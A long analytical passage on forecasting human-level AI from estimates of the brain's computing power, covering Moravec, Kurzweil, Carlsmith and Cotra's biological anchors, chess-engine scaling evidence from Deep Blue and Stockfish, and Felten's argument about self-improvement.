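Moravec had been making versions of this argument since the 1970s. *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1976) estimated that human vision applies 10,000 simple operations per second to images of a million points. The PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, needed at least 160 seconds for one such operation, which made it 1.6 million times too slow. Moravec thought the electronics industry could close a million-fold gap in ten years, and that machines might equal people "perhaps by the next decade". But the computing power available to AI programs barely grew until 1990, because researchers kept moving to cheaper machines.

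Hans Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* is the source of a longer dispute. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) contains an imaginary dialogue between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI, and several forecasters. In it, a fictional Moravec predicts human-level AI around 2010, when supercomputers would reach the 10 trillion operations per second that *Mind Children* estimated for the brain.

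Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, commented on the essay that this was uncharitable and probably a misreading. He quoted a passage in which Moravec made a forecast about hardware, expecting $10 million supercomputers to have the necessary computing power before 2010 and $1,000 personal computers to have it by 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo, who skimmed the book to check, reported that Moravec expected personal computers with human-equivalent power in 40 years, or about 2028. Another commenter, gwern, pointed out that the 1998 paper also treats hardware as a prerequisite, after which the research can start in earnest. Yudkowsky replied that Moravec might have revised his argument between 1988 and 1998 as the earlier version came to look less likely.

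The quoted passages support Christiano. In his 1998 paper, Moravec also explains why he did not expect AI to arrive with the first fast enough supercomputer. He argued that nobody would tie up a $20 million machine to imitate one person when millions of real people were available for much less. His estimate did rise, from 10 trillion operations per second in 1988 to 100 trillion by 1998.

But Moravec's defenders can't say he predicted only hardware either, because he also predicted human-level AI, though for decades after 2010. Kokotajlo found that *Mind Children* predicts that machines will surpass people in every important way within 50 years, or by about 2038. In 1998 Moravec compared advancing computers to a flood rising over a landscape of human skills, with arithmetic in the lowlands and social interaction and hand-eye coordination on the peaks. He expected the water to cover the peaks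 within another half century.

### How estimates of the brain differ

The other well-known forecasts of the period also relied on the growth of computing power. Vernor Vinge predicted in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within 30 years. According to Yudkowsky, Vinge was more willing to defend a range he gave in the same speech, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

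Bostrom's two estimates from 1998 show why figures for the brain's computing power vary so much. The lower one, 10¹⁴ operations per second, came from Moravec's retina method, which estimates the computing power needed to do the brain's work. He got the higher one, 10¹⁷, by counting everything the brain does, whether or not a program would need it. He assumed about 10¹¹ neurons with 5,000 synapses each, and 100 signals per second at each synapse, with about 5 bits per signal. Bostrom concluded that superhuman AI would probably arrive in the first third of the twenty-first century.

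The inventor Ray Kurzweil argued for a "law of accelerating returns", in which each generation of technology helps engineers build the next one faster, so the doubling time keeps getting shorter. In the Epoch AI essay *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) reports that in 1999 Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power at around 10¹⁶ operations per second and predicted human-level AI for 2029. By 2001, as Yudkowsky recounts it, Kurzweil's estimate was 2 × 10¹⁶, which he expected $1,000 to buy in 2023. He expected $1,000 to buy ten billion times as much by 2049. That implies a doubling time of about nine months, compared with recent estimates of 1.7 to 2.6 years.

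Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy is the most thorough review of how much computing power it would take to match the brain. He compared several methods, including counting synapses and scaling up from the retina, and most of his estimates fell between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough to do the brain's tasks, given the right software, and less than 10% likely that more than 10²¹ would be necessary.

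The next table starts from 100 MIPS for $1,000 in 1997 and gives the year when $1,000 would buy each level. It treats one instruction as equal to one FLOP, which is only roughly true.

| Operations per second | Source of the estimate | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | Moravec's retina figure, scaled by neurons | 2010 | 2017 | 2024 |
| 10¹⁴ | Moravec; Bostrom's lower estimate | 2017 | 2027 | 2037 |
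| 10¹⁵ | Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 2020 | 2032 | 2044 |
| 10¹⁶ | Kurzweil in 1999 | 2024 | 2037 | 2050 |
| 10¹⁷ | Bostrom's higher estimate | 2027 | 2042 | 2057 |

The dates range from 2010 to 2057, although every row uses the same starting point and a doubling time that someone considered reasonable. Using Carlsmith's figure of 10²¹ would add decades more.

### Adding the cost of training

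All these figures are for running a program with the brain's abilities and leave out the computation needed to produce it. Yudkowsky points out that this omission was natural in 1988, when programmers wrote a chess program by hand and then ran it. Nobody could have known that the leading method 20 years later would need an enormous training computation first.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, took training into account in a 2020 draft report known as "biological anchors". She estimated how many parameters a neural network would need to match the brain, how many examples it would take to train such a network, and how much computation the training would require. She then estimated when someone could afford that much computation, allowing for cheaper hardware and for better algorithms, which she expected to halve the computation needed every two to three years.

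Because the first steps are so uncertain, Cotra used several comparisons with biology, the anchors of the title. One was the computing a person's brain does while the person grows up. Another was the computing done by all the nervous systems in the history of evolution, which is far more. She gave most of the weight to estimates between these extremes, for training a network about the size of the brain with modern methods. According to a comment by Kokotajlo, she gave a 50% chance that 10³⁵ FLOP would be enough with the algorithms of 2020.

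Cotra forecast when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives her results as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Two years after her forecast, she moved her own median to about 2040 in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*.

The largest known training run, as of 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and 10³⁵ FLOP is about 200 million times as much. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, it would reach 10³⁵ FLOP in about 12 years, by 2037, even without better algorithms. Limits on money and chips will probably slow that growth before then, but better algorithms would lower the requirement. Cotra's dates therefore depend heavily on trends in spending and algorithms that have little to do with the brain.

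Erdil makes the smaller comparison, with the computation a brain does in a single lifetime. A 30-year-old has lived for about a billion seconds, so a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second does about 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. By his account, the largest training runs passed this level around 2023, and developers also had enough computing power to run a brain-sized program and, for most tasks, as much training data as a person gets. He concludes that they still lacked an algorithm as good as the brain's.

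Erdil then estimated how long finding that algorithm would take. He estimated that developers had already used 10²⁶ to 10³⁰ FLOP on the search, and that evolution could have used at most 10⁴⁵. He assumed that the search was equally likely to succeed within each factor of ten in between. A thousandfold increase by 2030 would cover three of about 15 factors of ten, giving a 20% chance of success, which he halved in case the model was wrong. He considered the resulting 10% too low because developers, unlike evolution, can make up for a worse algorithm with more training.

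The calculation helps show that near-term human-level AI is hard to rule out. But the equal weights reflect ignorance about where the answer lies, so the 10% is not a measurement. The biological anchors are too far apart to settle much. The estimate for one lifetime is 10²⁴ FLOP, while Yudkowsky recalls someone calculating 10⁴³ for all of evolution, which is 63 doublings more. Those doublings take about 26 years if training compute doubles every five months and 126 years if it doubles every two years.

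### Hardware without the program

The most common objection to these forecasts is, in the economist Robin Hanson's words, that "AI takes software, not just hardware." Muehlhauser, who quotes this in his essay for MIRI, describes a case where hardware trends would be more informative. If researchers could scan a human brain and simulate it in detail, they wouldn't have to invent the software, and the remaining work might be mostly engineering. But when he wrote, nobody had done this even for *C. elegans*, a worm with about 300 neurons, and he thought the necessary progress in neuroscience was probably harder to predict than progress in hardware.

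Yudkowsky goes further and argues that the brain's computing power is almost irrelevant to when human-level AI arrives. He says the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building AI, and how much computing power AI requires at each level of knowledge. Only the first has a known trend. Since knowledge mostly accumulates, the requirement keeps falling, and human-level AI arrives when the growing supply of computing power meets it. In his account, estimating the brain's speed doesn't establish how much computing power AI requires at a given time or how fast that requirement falls.

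Yudkowsky supports this with an analogy to electricity. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and chips obviously use energy differently. He argues that they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computing power seems more reasonable only because people know less about how either turns computation into intelligence.

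Most neurons fire fewer than 200 times per second, so a brain can take no more than about 100 sequential steps in half a second. It makes up for this by doing a vast number of things at once. A computer can carry out a billion steps in sequence, and it can also imitate parallel work by doing the pieces in turn. Adding neurons doesn't let a brain imitate a long sequence of steps. Yudkowsky therefore considers it certain that a good enough designer could match the brain with fewer operations than the brain uses. This is a reason to think that brain-based estimates are too high in principle, but not a way to predict when anyone will find such a design.

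The electricity comparison is more persuasive against treating the brain's speed as a precise threshold than against using it as a rough guide. Computation limits what a program can do much more directly than wattage does, and a method that needs a trillion times the brain's computation would have been useless to researchers in 1998 whatever they knew. Yudkowsky's imaginary opponent from Open Philanthropy also objects that Yudkowsky calls Cotra's estimate uninformative but says it is too late. Yudkowsky concedes that the objection is partly fair. He replies that the method provides very little information about the date and that, on other grounds, he expects AI before 2050.

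Finally, Yudkowsky cites a rule he attributes to the writer Charles Platt, that people always predict human-level AI is about 30 years away. Vinge's headline figure was 30 years, Kurzweil's 1999 forecast was for 2029, and Cotra's 2020 median was about 2050. The pattern suggests that forecasters adjust uncertain inputs until the answer sounds reasonable. But a few chosen examples can't establish the pattern, and some forecasts don't fit it. Moravec's 1976 essay gave about ten years, and Cotra's revised median was 18 years away.

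### Whether compute is still the best guide

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written widely on AI forecasting, gave the most substantial reply in a comment on the essay. He described AI progress as the product of computing power, research effort and time. Computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of people working on AI had grown by only a few. He argued that forecasters should consider all three factors but pay most attention to computing power, because it had changed the most.

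Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, objected that algorithms can improve even if the number of researchers stays constant, because the same people keep discovering things. She asked whether older methods, such as those behind the chatbots of the 1960s, could match modern systems with any reasonable increase in compute. Mark Xu, another commenter, suggested that each algorithm has a range in which more compute helps, beyond which it hardly improves. In his view, new algorithms matter mainly because they extend this range, so compute can account for most of the measured progress even though new ideas were necessary to use it.

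Shulman's argument is a good reason to watch compute, but it gives little support to the claim that AI becomes human-like when computers match the brain's speed. A forecaster can accept that more compute produces more capable AI without knowing how much is enough. Kosoy argued that if researchers find the best algorithm for each level of compute fairly quickly, they should have matched the brain soon after their computers did. Yet by Yudkowsky's dating, computers had passed Moravec's estimate in 2008, and there was still no human-level AI.

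The writer of another comment, apparently also Christiano, thought that forecasts of this kind had done well compared with other methods, and that anyone who calls them a trick that never works should say what would have worked better. There is some evidence for this. Erdil describes how Hanson asked AI experts in 2012 what fraction of the way to human-level ability the field had come in 20 years, then extrapolated from their answers to a date a century or more away. Muehlhauser quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who said in 2009 that a few thousand years seemed more reasonable to him than several decades. Given the progress since 2012, both forecasts look much too late. But the most common answer in a 1973 survey, also in Muehlhauser's essay, was more than 50 years, which was better than Moravec's 1976 forecast and did not rely on any estimate of the brain's computing power.

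Erdil makes a narrower claim than Shulman. He thinks that extending past results is often more reliable for tasks that AI can already do at least passably, and he recommends reasoning from the brain for tasks that AI cannot yet do, because there is no trend to extend. His example is a 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do. It left out programming, mathematics and answering questions, which all became important within a decade, so a forecaster who extended the table's trends would have missed them. The brain shows that such abilities are possible with a certain amount of computing power, but a 2016 estimate of that amount would not have shown that language models would be the way to achieve them.

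### The hardware forecasts in 2026

Moravec's hardware forecast has held up well. Supercomputers reached his 1988 figure of 10 trillion operations per second in the early 2000s, ahead of his date. A chip that Nvidia sold for about $34,000 in 2022 does about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 3 × 10¹³ for each $1,000. If price-performance then grew 1.3- to 1.5-fold a year, $1,000 would buy his 1998 figure of 10¹⁴ operations per second between 2025 and 2027, within the decade he named. The date would be later if the calculation used longer numbers or included the price of the rest of the computer.

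Moravec was right partly for reasons he didn't foresee. He expected chip makers to start using components based on quantum interference within about a decade, and thought this might speed up progress further. Instead, chip makers kept shrinking ordinary transistors, and much of the later gain came from chips with thousands of simple processors and from using fewer bits to represent each number.

Bostrom's hardware forecast was also correct. The fastest supercomputer passed 10¹⁷ operations per second in 2018, within his range of 2015 to 2024. Kurzweil's forecast was much too early. In 2023, $1,000 bought several hundred times less than the 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second he had predicted, and at recent rates of improvement it won't buy that much until about 2040 or later. He had assumed the doubling time would keep shrinking, but it got longer.

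The forecasts of human-level AI are harder to score, because most of their dates have not arrived. Vinge's 30-year forecast ended in 2023, but his wider range extends to 2030. Kurzweil's date is 2029, and Moravec's 50-year forecast ends in 2048. The RAND review by Sarma and colleagues puts the central estimates of current compute-based models in the 2030s, so any of these older forecasts could be a few years early or late. That would be impressive for predictions made in the 1990s.

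Even if human-level AI arrived when Moravec predicted, that would be weak support for the idea that matching the brain's speed produces it. Supercomputers had as much computing power as Moravec's brain estimate years before anyone knew how to train large neural networks. When broadly capable systems did appear, training them had taken far more computation than Moravec allowed for. AI also gained abilities in a different order from the one he imagined, since programs could hold a fluent conversation before robots could handle household objects as well as a person. Yudkowsky's essay suggests a simpler test. If human-level computing power readily leads to human-level ability, then much smaller amounts should have given robots the agility and vision of a spider long ago.

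## Chess: how playing strength rises with computing power

Chess offers the longest record for testing whether ability rises in step with computing power, the fourth premise of the argument from Moore's law. Programs have played complete games since 1957, and researchers know how well many of them played and how many positions they examined each second. Over six decades, programs gained about 240 points on chess players' rating scale for every tenfold increase in computing power. But programs also got better at using their computers, and the same gain can look slow or fast depending on how playing strength is measured.

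### How a chess program looks ahead

A chess program tries each legal move, then each reply to that move, then each answer to the reply. Computer scientists call the resulting set of branching positions a game tree, and one move by one player a ply. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, traces the basic method to the mathematician Claude Shannon, who outlined it in 1949:

1. The program follows every sequence of moves down to a chosen depth.
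2. An evaluation function gives each position at that depth a number, usually an estimate of how many pawns' worth the program is ahead.
3. The program works backwards. Where it is the program's turn, a position gets the highest value among the positions it can lead to. Where it is the opponent's turn, the position gets the lowest, because the opponent will choose the move that is worst for the program.
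4. The program plays the move with the highest resulting value.

With this rule, called minimax, a computer fast enough to follow every line to the end of the game would play perfectly. Real programs have to stop much earlier. They go wrong when the evaluation function scores a position inaccurately or when the decisive move lies beyond the last ply they examine.

Each extra ply a chess program looks ahead multiplies the work. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) give a simple example in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*. If every position offered 10 moves, a program would have to evaluate 10⁴ positions to look four plies ahead and 10⁶ to look six plies ahead. In general, with b moves per position, looking d plies ahead means evaluating b^d positions, so computing power has to grow exponentially for the search to deepen at a steady rate.

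Alpha-beta pruning reduces the work by letting a program reject a bad move as soon as it finds one strong reply. If a move loses the queen, for example, the program can skip the opponent's other replies. Examining the best moves first cuts the number of positions to roughly b^(d/2), so the same computer can search about twice as deep, but examining the worst moves first saves nothing. By Hsu's figures, even a modern program has to examine up to a thousand times as many positions to look four plies further. That is a factor of up to 5.6 per ply, and at that rate a computer ten times as fast can search only about 1.3 plies deeper.

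Programmers found other improvements that needed little extra computing. A program that stops searching halfway through an exchange of pieces may count a queen as won when it is about to lose its own. Quiescence search fixes this by following captures until they run out. Hsu cites an early measurement that it improved play as much as searching four plies deeper, though it usually increased the number of positions only two to four times. On those figures, quiescence search strengthened play as much as a computer 250 to 500 times as fast.

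### What an Elo rating measures

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, A's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 50%. A lead of 100 rating points raises the expected score to 64%, 200 points to 76%, and 400 points to 91%. The expected score depends only on the difference between the two ratings, so a rating of 2,800 is meaningful only in comparison with other players' ratings.

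The formula is simpler when written as odds, meaning A's expected score divided by B's. The odds equal 10^((R_A − R_B)/400), so every 400 points added to A's lead multiplies them by ten. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) describes the statistical model behind this formula. Each player has a number for strength, and a player's expected score is their share of the two players' combined strength. A player with strength 3 therefore has an expected score of 75% against a player with strength 1. A player's Elo rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of their strength.

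### Deep Blue and the 1997 match

Early programmers tried to imitate how people think about chess. According to Hsu, the program Chess 4.5 first showed in the late 1970s that faster hardware might work better. In 1988 Deep Thought, which searched about 700,000 positions per second, became the first machine to beat a grandmaster in tournament play. Part of its team then moved to IBM and built Deep Blue.

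*Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) describes the machine that played Garry Kasparov in 1997. It had 480 special chess chips, controlled in groups of 16 by 30 general-purpose processors. Each chip searched 2 to 2.5 million positions per second, and an ordinary processor would have needed up to 40,000 instructions per position. Hsu gives the machine's sustained speed as 200 million positions per second. Its match average for searches longer than a minute was lower, at 126 million, because it slowed down in positions with long sequences of forcing moves. In three minutes it searched about 12 plies ahead along every line and up to about 40 plies along forcing lines.

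An earlier version of Deep Blue lost to Kasparov 4–2 in February 1996. The score was level after four games, but by then Kasparov had found the machine's weaknesses, and he won the last two easily. Hsu concluded that speed alone had not been enough. The team more than doubled the number of chips for the rematch, but spent most of its time on the evaluation function, which grew from about 6,400 features of a position to more than 8,000. Some of the new features addressed mistakes from the 1996 match, and others came from test games against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin. Deep Blue won the rematch 3.5–2.5 on 11 May 1997.

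The IBM team had planned its hardware on the estimate that a tenfold increase in speed would add 200 Elo points. The machine had searched 50 to 100 million positions per second in 1996, so by that estimate its higher speed in 1997 would have added only 20 to 80 points. Its score against Kasparov rose from 33% to 58%, a gain of about 180 points by the Elo formula. Six games per match are far too few to establish that better chess knowledge contributed more than speed.

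### Sixty years of ratings and computing power

Thompson and his co-authors collected data on chess programs from 1957 to 2019. They used games against people up to 2006 and games between programs after that, when the best programs had become stronger than any person. They measured computing power in positions per second and fitted a straight line to the ratings of 31 programs against the logarithm of computing power. Each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points, or about 73 points per doubling. Computing power explained 88% of the variation in ratings.

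Other estimates are similar. In *Robot*, Moravec (1998) estimated that chess programs rose from a rating of 800 in 1956 to over 2,700 in 1997, while the number of move sequences they could explore grew ten-millionfold. That is about 270 points per tenfold increase. For Go, Thompson and his co-authors found a gain of 246 points per tenfold increase in computing power, which explained only 49% of the variation.

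The 88% figure doesn't mean that faster computers caused 88% of the progress, because programmers improved their methods throughout the period, and the programs with the most computing power also tended to have the best software. In the same data, the calendar year explains 88% of the variation in computing power. If programmers had added 20 points every year through better methods alone, most of that gain would have shown up in a regression as an effect of computing power. Positions per second also partly measures software quality, since a well-written program examines more positions on the same chip.

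Thompson and colleagues tested for this problem by comparing changes instead of levels, checking whether ratings rose more from one observation to the next when computing power rose more. The gain fell to 93 points per tenfold increase in computing power, with a standard error of 55, and computing power explained only 3% of the variation. They note that the test is demanding, because programmers may need time to make full use of a faster machine. They also base their claim that more computing power causes better play mainly on engineering experiments, not on the regression. Even so, the weak result shows that the 88% depends almost entirely on two long upward trends.

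### One program on slower and slower machines

An experiment can avoid this problem by running the same program with different amounts of computing power. Hippke (2021), in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, did this with Stockfish 8, a leading open-source program from 2016. He had it play a copy of itself that had half the thinking time, measured how many Elo points the slower copy lost, and repeated the test at lower and lower speeds.

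| Positions searched per move | Elo rating | Points lost by the last halving |
|---|---|---|
| 17,476,000 | 3,302 | – |
| 8,738,000 | 3,288 | 14 |
| 4,369,000 | 3,268 | 20 |
| 2,185,000 | 3,240 | 28 |
| 1,092,000 | 3,205 | 35 |
| 546,000 | 3,097 | 108 |
| 273,000 | 3,030 | 67 |
| 137,000 | 2,977 | 53 |
| 68,000 | 2,802 | 175 |
| 34,000 | 2,716 | 86 |
| 17,000 | 2,439 | 277 |
| 8,500 | 2,238 | 201 |
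| 4,300 | 1,903 | 335 |

Less computing power made the program weaker at every step, which is much better evidence of cause and effect than a correlation across decades. But the loss per tenfold cut in computing power rose from about 80 points over the first four halvings to about 750 over the last four. The results for individual steps are noisy (Hippke played 100 games for each of the early ones and 1,000 for each of the later ones), but the noise is far too small to explain that difference.

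The point at which extra computing power stops helping much depends on the program. Hippke compared his results with a similar experiment on Houdini 3, a program from 2013. Houdini still gained at least 70 points per doubling up to about 4 million positions per move, while Stockfish 8 fell below that rate at around 1 million. Draws may also contribute to the flattening, since two very strong copies of the same program rarely beat each other.

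Hippke then matched these speeds to home computers of different years. He found that Stockfish 8 would have played at Kasparov's level on a PC from 1997, the year IBM needed 480 special chips to reach that level. PC programs running on the hardware of their own time reached it only in about 2006, so better software gave about the same gain as ten years of hardware progress. He warns that his match between speeds and years could be off by a factor of a few for pre-2000 computers.

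The difference in the amount of searching is larger still. Stockfish 8 reached Kasparov's rating of about 2,850 by searching somewhere between 68,000 and 137,000 positions per move. At its average speed in the match, Deep Blue searched about 23 billion positions in three minutes, well over 100,000 times as many. This comparison is rough, because Kasparov's rating came from games between people and Stockfish's from games between programs, and Deep Blue and Stockfish may count positions differently.

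### Dividing the credit between hardware and software

In a second experiment, *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke compared Stockfish 3 from 2013 with Stockfish 13 from 2021. Good home processors became about eight times as fast at running Stockfish over those years. He found that the old version needed 32 times as much computing power as the new one to play equally well, at least in games lasting 30 seconds or less.

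Giving the old version eight times the computing power raised its rating by 189 Elo points. The gap between the versions was 379 points in independent tests and 631 in the Stockfish team's own tests, so Hippke attributed 30% to 50% of the progress to hardware and the rest to software. But both gaps come from tests on comparable hardware, so they exclude the gain from faster processors, and dividing 189 by them overstates hardware's share. Counting doublings avoids this problem. Hardware improved by three doublings and software by the equivalent of five, so software accounts for about 62% of the progress.

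Thompson's regression and Hippke's experiments therefore divide the gains between computing power and software very differently. In the regression, any software improvement that arrived at the same time as faster machines counts toward computing power. Thompson and his co-authors acknowledge that computing power's contribution implicitly includes the algorithm changes needed to use it. In Hippke's comparison, everything that makes the new version stronger on the same machine counts as software, including methods that programmers developed because they expected faster machines.

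In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Paul Christiano (2021) explains why there is no single correct way to split chess progress between software and hardware. He separates progress into better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers, and proposes two tests. The first runs the new program on old hardware and measures how little computing power it needs to beat the old program. The second runs the old program on new hardware and increases its computing power until it can compete. If the new program could win with 1% of the old hardware, but the old program needed 10,000 times the new hardware, software would have improved a hundredfold by the first test and ten-thousandfold by the second.

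The results can differ because some methods help only on fast machines. Leela Chess Zero evaluates positions with a neural network, and programs of this kind can beat conventional ones on modern hardware. But according to *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Hippke's first post on the subject, Leela needs about twice as much computing power as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3,000 on an old PC. Training such a network would also have been far too expensive in the 1990s, so the idea would have been of little use then.

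This also helps explain why Thompson's data can follow a straight line while Stockfish 8 follows a curve. Each program gains less and less from extra computing power, but by the time the gains become small, programmers have written a new program that uses the faster machines better, so a line through the best programs of each period connects points from many curves.

Some software progress depends indirectly on hardware. Developers test a change to Stockfish by having it play thousands of fast games, and nobody could have run that many in 1997. Christiano wanted to leave out knowledge that took more computation to produce than earlier programmers had. Hippke's result shows that a 1997 PC could have run the program, but not that anyone could have written it then.

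It can be hard to separate the effects of better hardware and better software, even for a single jump in ratings. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found that the best rating on a long-running Swedish list rose roughly in a straight line from 1984 to 2018, except in 2008, when it jumped by about four years' worth of progress. The list's maintainers had moved some programs to faster computers and added a much stronger version of the program Rybka at the same time.

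### Moravec's chess check

Moravec also used Deep Blue to check his estimate that the human brain does the work of a 100-million-MIPS computer. He calculated that Deep Blue's chips processed chess moves as fast as a general-purpose computer with 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of that figure. Since Deep Blue and Kasparov played about equally well, the two numbers are consistent if Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, which Moravec thought was plausible.

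However, he had not measured that fraction independently. If his estimate for the brain had been ten times as high, Kasparov would have needed to use only one part in 300, which sounds just as plausible. Hsu's figures put Deep Blue at about a twelfth of the brain estimate, since 200 million positions per second at up to 40,000 instructions per position is the work of an 8-million-MIPS computer.

Hippke's experiment creates a bigger problem for the check. By Moravec's price figures, a $1,000 computer ran at about 100 MIPS in 1997. If such a machine could play at Kasparov's level with a better program, the same reasoning implies that Kasparov used about a millionth of his brainpower. The computing power a chess program needs depends on how good the program is, so we can learn very little about the brain from it.

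### Felten's argument about self-improvement

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. The computer scientist Edward Felten used chess to question this in a 2018 post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. He noted that over more than 30 years, computing power and algorithm performance both grew exponentially, while the Elo ratings of chess programs rose almost linearly.

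Felten asked what would happen if designing machines worked the same way. A machine's intelligence, I, would be the input, and its contribution to further progress would rise only with the logarithm of I:

dI/dt = k log I

Under this equation, intelligence after time T grows like T log T, barely faster than a straight line, so there would be no explosion. Felten admitted that nobody knows whether machine design resembles chess, but he found it very plausible and thought that people who predict an explosion should have to explain why machine design is different.

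His argument relies on Elo being what he calls the natural measure of chess skill. But Elo is a logarithm of the odds, so exponential growth in the odds appears as a straight line. A gain of 242 points multiplies the odds by 10^(242/400), or about 4, which means the odds rise as computing power to the power 0.6. Thompson and his co-authors report an average gain of 37.6 points a year, which is linear growth in Elo but exponential growth of 24% a year in the odds. The next table applies their slope to a program that starts equal to its opponent and then gets more computing power while the opponent stays the same.

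| Computing power | Elo lead | Odds | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 10× | 242 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 100× | 484 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 1,000× | 726 | 65 to 1 | 98.5% |
| 10,000× | 968 | 263 to 1 | 99.6% |

In the same games, the Elo lead grows steadily, the odds grow faster and faster, and the expected score levels off.

If odds replace Elo in Felten's equation, the rate of improvement becomes proportional to I^0.6, and intelligence grows like T^2.5. In ten times as much time, it would increase about 300-fold. This is much faster than linear growth but slower than exponential growth. If the exponent on I were 1, growth would be exponential, and with any exponent above 1, intelligence would reach infinity in a finite time.

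Chess's exponent of 0.6 does not hold for every game. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained programs to play Hex, where each player tries to connect two sides of a board. A program with twice as much compute as its opponent won about two-thirds of the time, or odds of 2 to 1, so strength rose in direct proportion to compute, an exponent of 1. The same was true in a toy model where each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. The Hex and chess exponents are not strictly comparable, because Jones's result concerns compute used in training, while Thompson's chess data concern speed during play.

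These calculations support part of Felten's argument. Good was wrong to call an explosion unquestionable, because returns like those in chess would not produce one even if output is measured in odds. But the claim that growth would be barely more than linear depends on measuring output in Elo, and nobody knows what exponent machine design would have on any scale.

### Which scale measures what people care about

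The choice of scale also affects predictions about competition between AI developers. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) compare a developer whose spending on training grows exponentially with one whose budget stays fixed. Both developers benefit from cheaper chips and better algorithms. The researchers prove that the gap between the two eventually closes on any measure with an upper limit, because both approach that limit. The gap can last or keep growing on a measure without a limit.

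Chess has both kinds of measure, Elo rating and expected score. Suppose two programs start out equally strong, and one's computing power grows tenfold relative to the other's every decade. Its Elo lead would increase by 242 points each decade for as long as the relation between computing power and Elo held. Its expected score would reach 80% after the first decade and could then rise only to 100%, so someone who just wanted to win would soon have little reason to pay for more computing power.

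Fogelson and his co-authors give the example of two software engineers who use AI to write code. One checks the code at regular intervals and wants it to be correct each time, so she gains little from a better system once accuracy is near 100%. The other wants the system to complete longer and longer tasks, and there is no obvious limit to how long a task can be. More computing power could keep helping the second engineer long after the first stops noticing a difference.

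A measure with a maximum score can also hide large differences in ability. Hippke had Stockfish 14 play 1,000 games against Rebel 6, an old program from a series that was among the strongest of its time. Stockfish won every game, which showed that it was stronger but not by how much.

Felten's case is stronger in fields that measure performance in a unit people care about directly. In weather forecasting, Thompson and his co-authors found that the error in three-day temperature forecasts was about a third of a degree Fahrenheit lower for each tenfold increase in computing power. The error fell from 5.8 degrees in 1972 to 3.0 degrees in 2017. For a farmer who wants to know whether there will be frost, these diminishing returns are real and not a product of a logarithmic rating scale.

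The chess record supports the claim that more computing power produces more ability. The claim that ability rises "in step" with computing power has no definite meaning without a specified measure of ability, and researchers have no agreed unit for skill at designing AI systems.

### What Deep Blue could not do

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion with hardware built for chess, which did not give IBM a general method for other tasks. Its chips contained a move generator laid out as an 8-by-8 silicon chessboard, and they judged positions by features such as king safety and pawn structure. The team could change each feature's weight, but adding new features to the evaluation hardware required making new chips. Moravec estimated the machine's general-purpose power at about 1,000 MIPS, a three-thousandth of its speed at chess.

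A 1997 column in the Washington Examiner denied that such brute-force calculation was artificial intelligence. It reserved the term for attempts to make machines imitate human thinking, which it said had failed at chess. This definition is narrow, since search is a standard AI method, but the column made a fair point that the machine's success implied little about other intellectual work.

Deep Blue's approach did not work even for Go. After one move by each player, chess has 400 possible positions and Go has more than 130,000, so the computation needed to look ahead grows much faster in Go. Go programs reached advanced amateur level only after a new search method appeared in 2006, and then only on a small board. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Thompson and his co-authors roughly estimate that AlphaGo used about 7,500 times Deep Blue's computing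 power. AlphaGo also used neural networks that had learned to evaluate positions and suggest moves.

DeepMind later developed a more general method called AlphaZero, which learns a game entirely by playing against itself, so programmers don't have to list the features of a good position. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that the Elo ratings of programs trained this way rise with the logarithm of training compute in Hex, Connect Four and Pentago. But the method is designed for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Such games have exact rules and a clear result, and a program can practice by playing millions of them. Conversation and running a business have much less exact rules, much less clear results and far fewer opportunities for practice, and a chess rating does not show how much computing power those tasks require.

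## Algorithmic progress and effective compute

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same result with less computation. Better methods have improved computer chess, image recognition and language processing without faster chips. For language models, estimates of the yearly reduction in computation needed range from about threefold to 60-fold. Part of that gain may be available only to developers who also keep using more computing power, which makes it hard to treat algorithmic progress as a separate trend in forecasts.

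Researchers combine better methods and bigger computers in a quantity called effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × efficiency gain since a reference date

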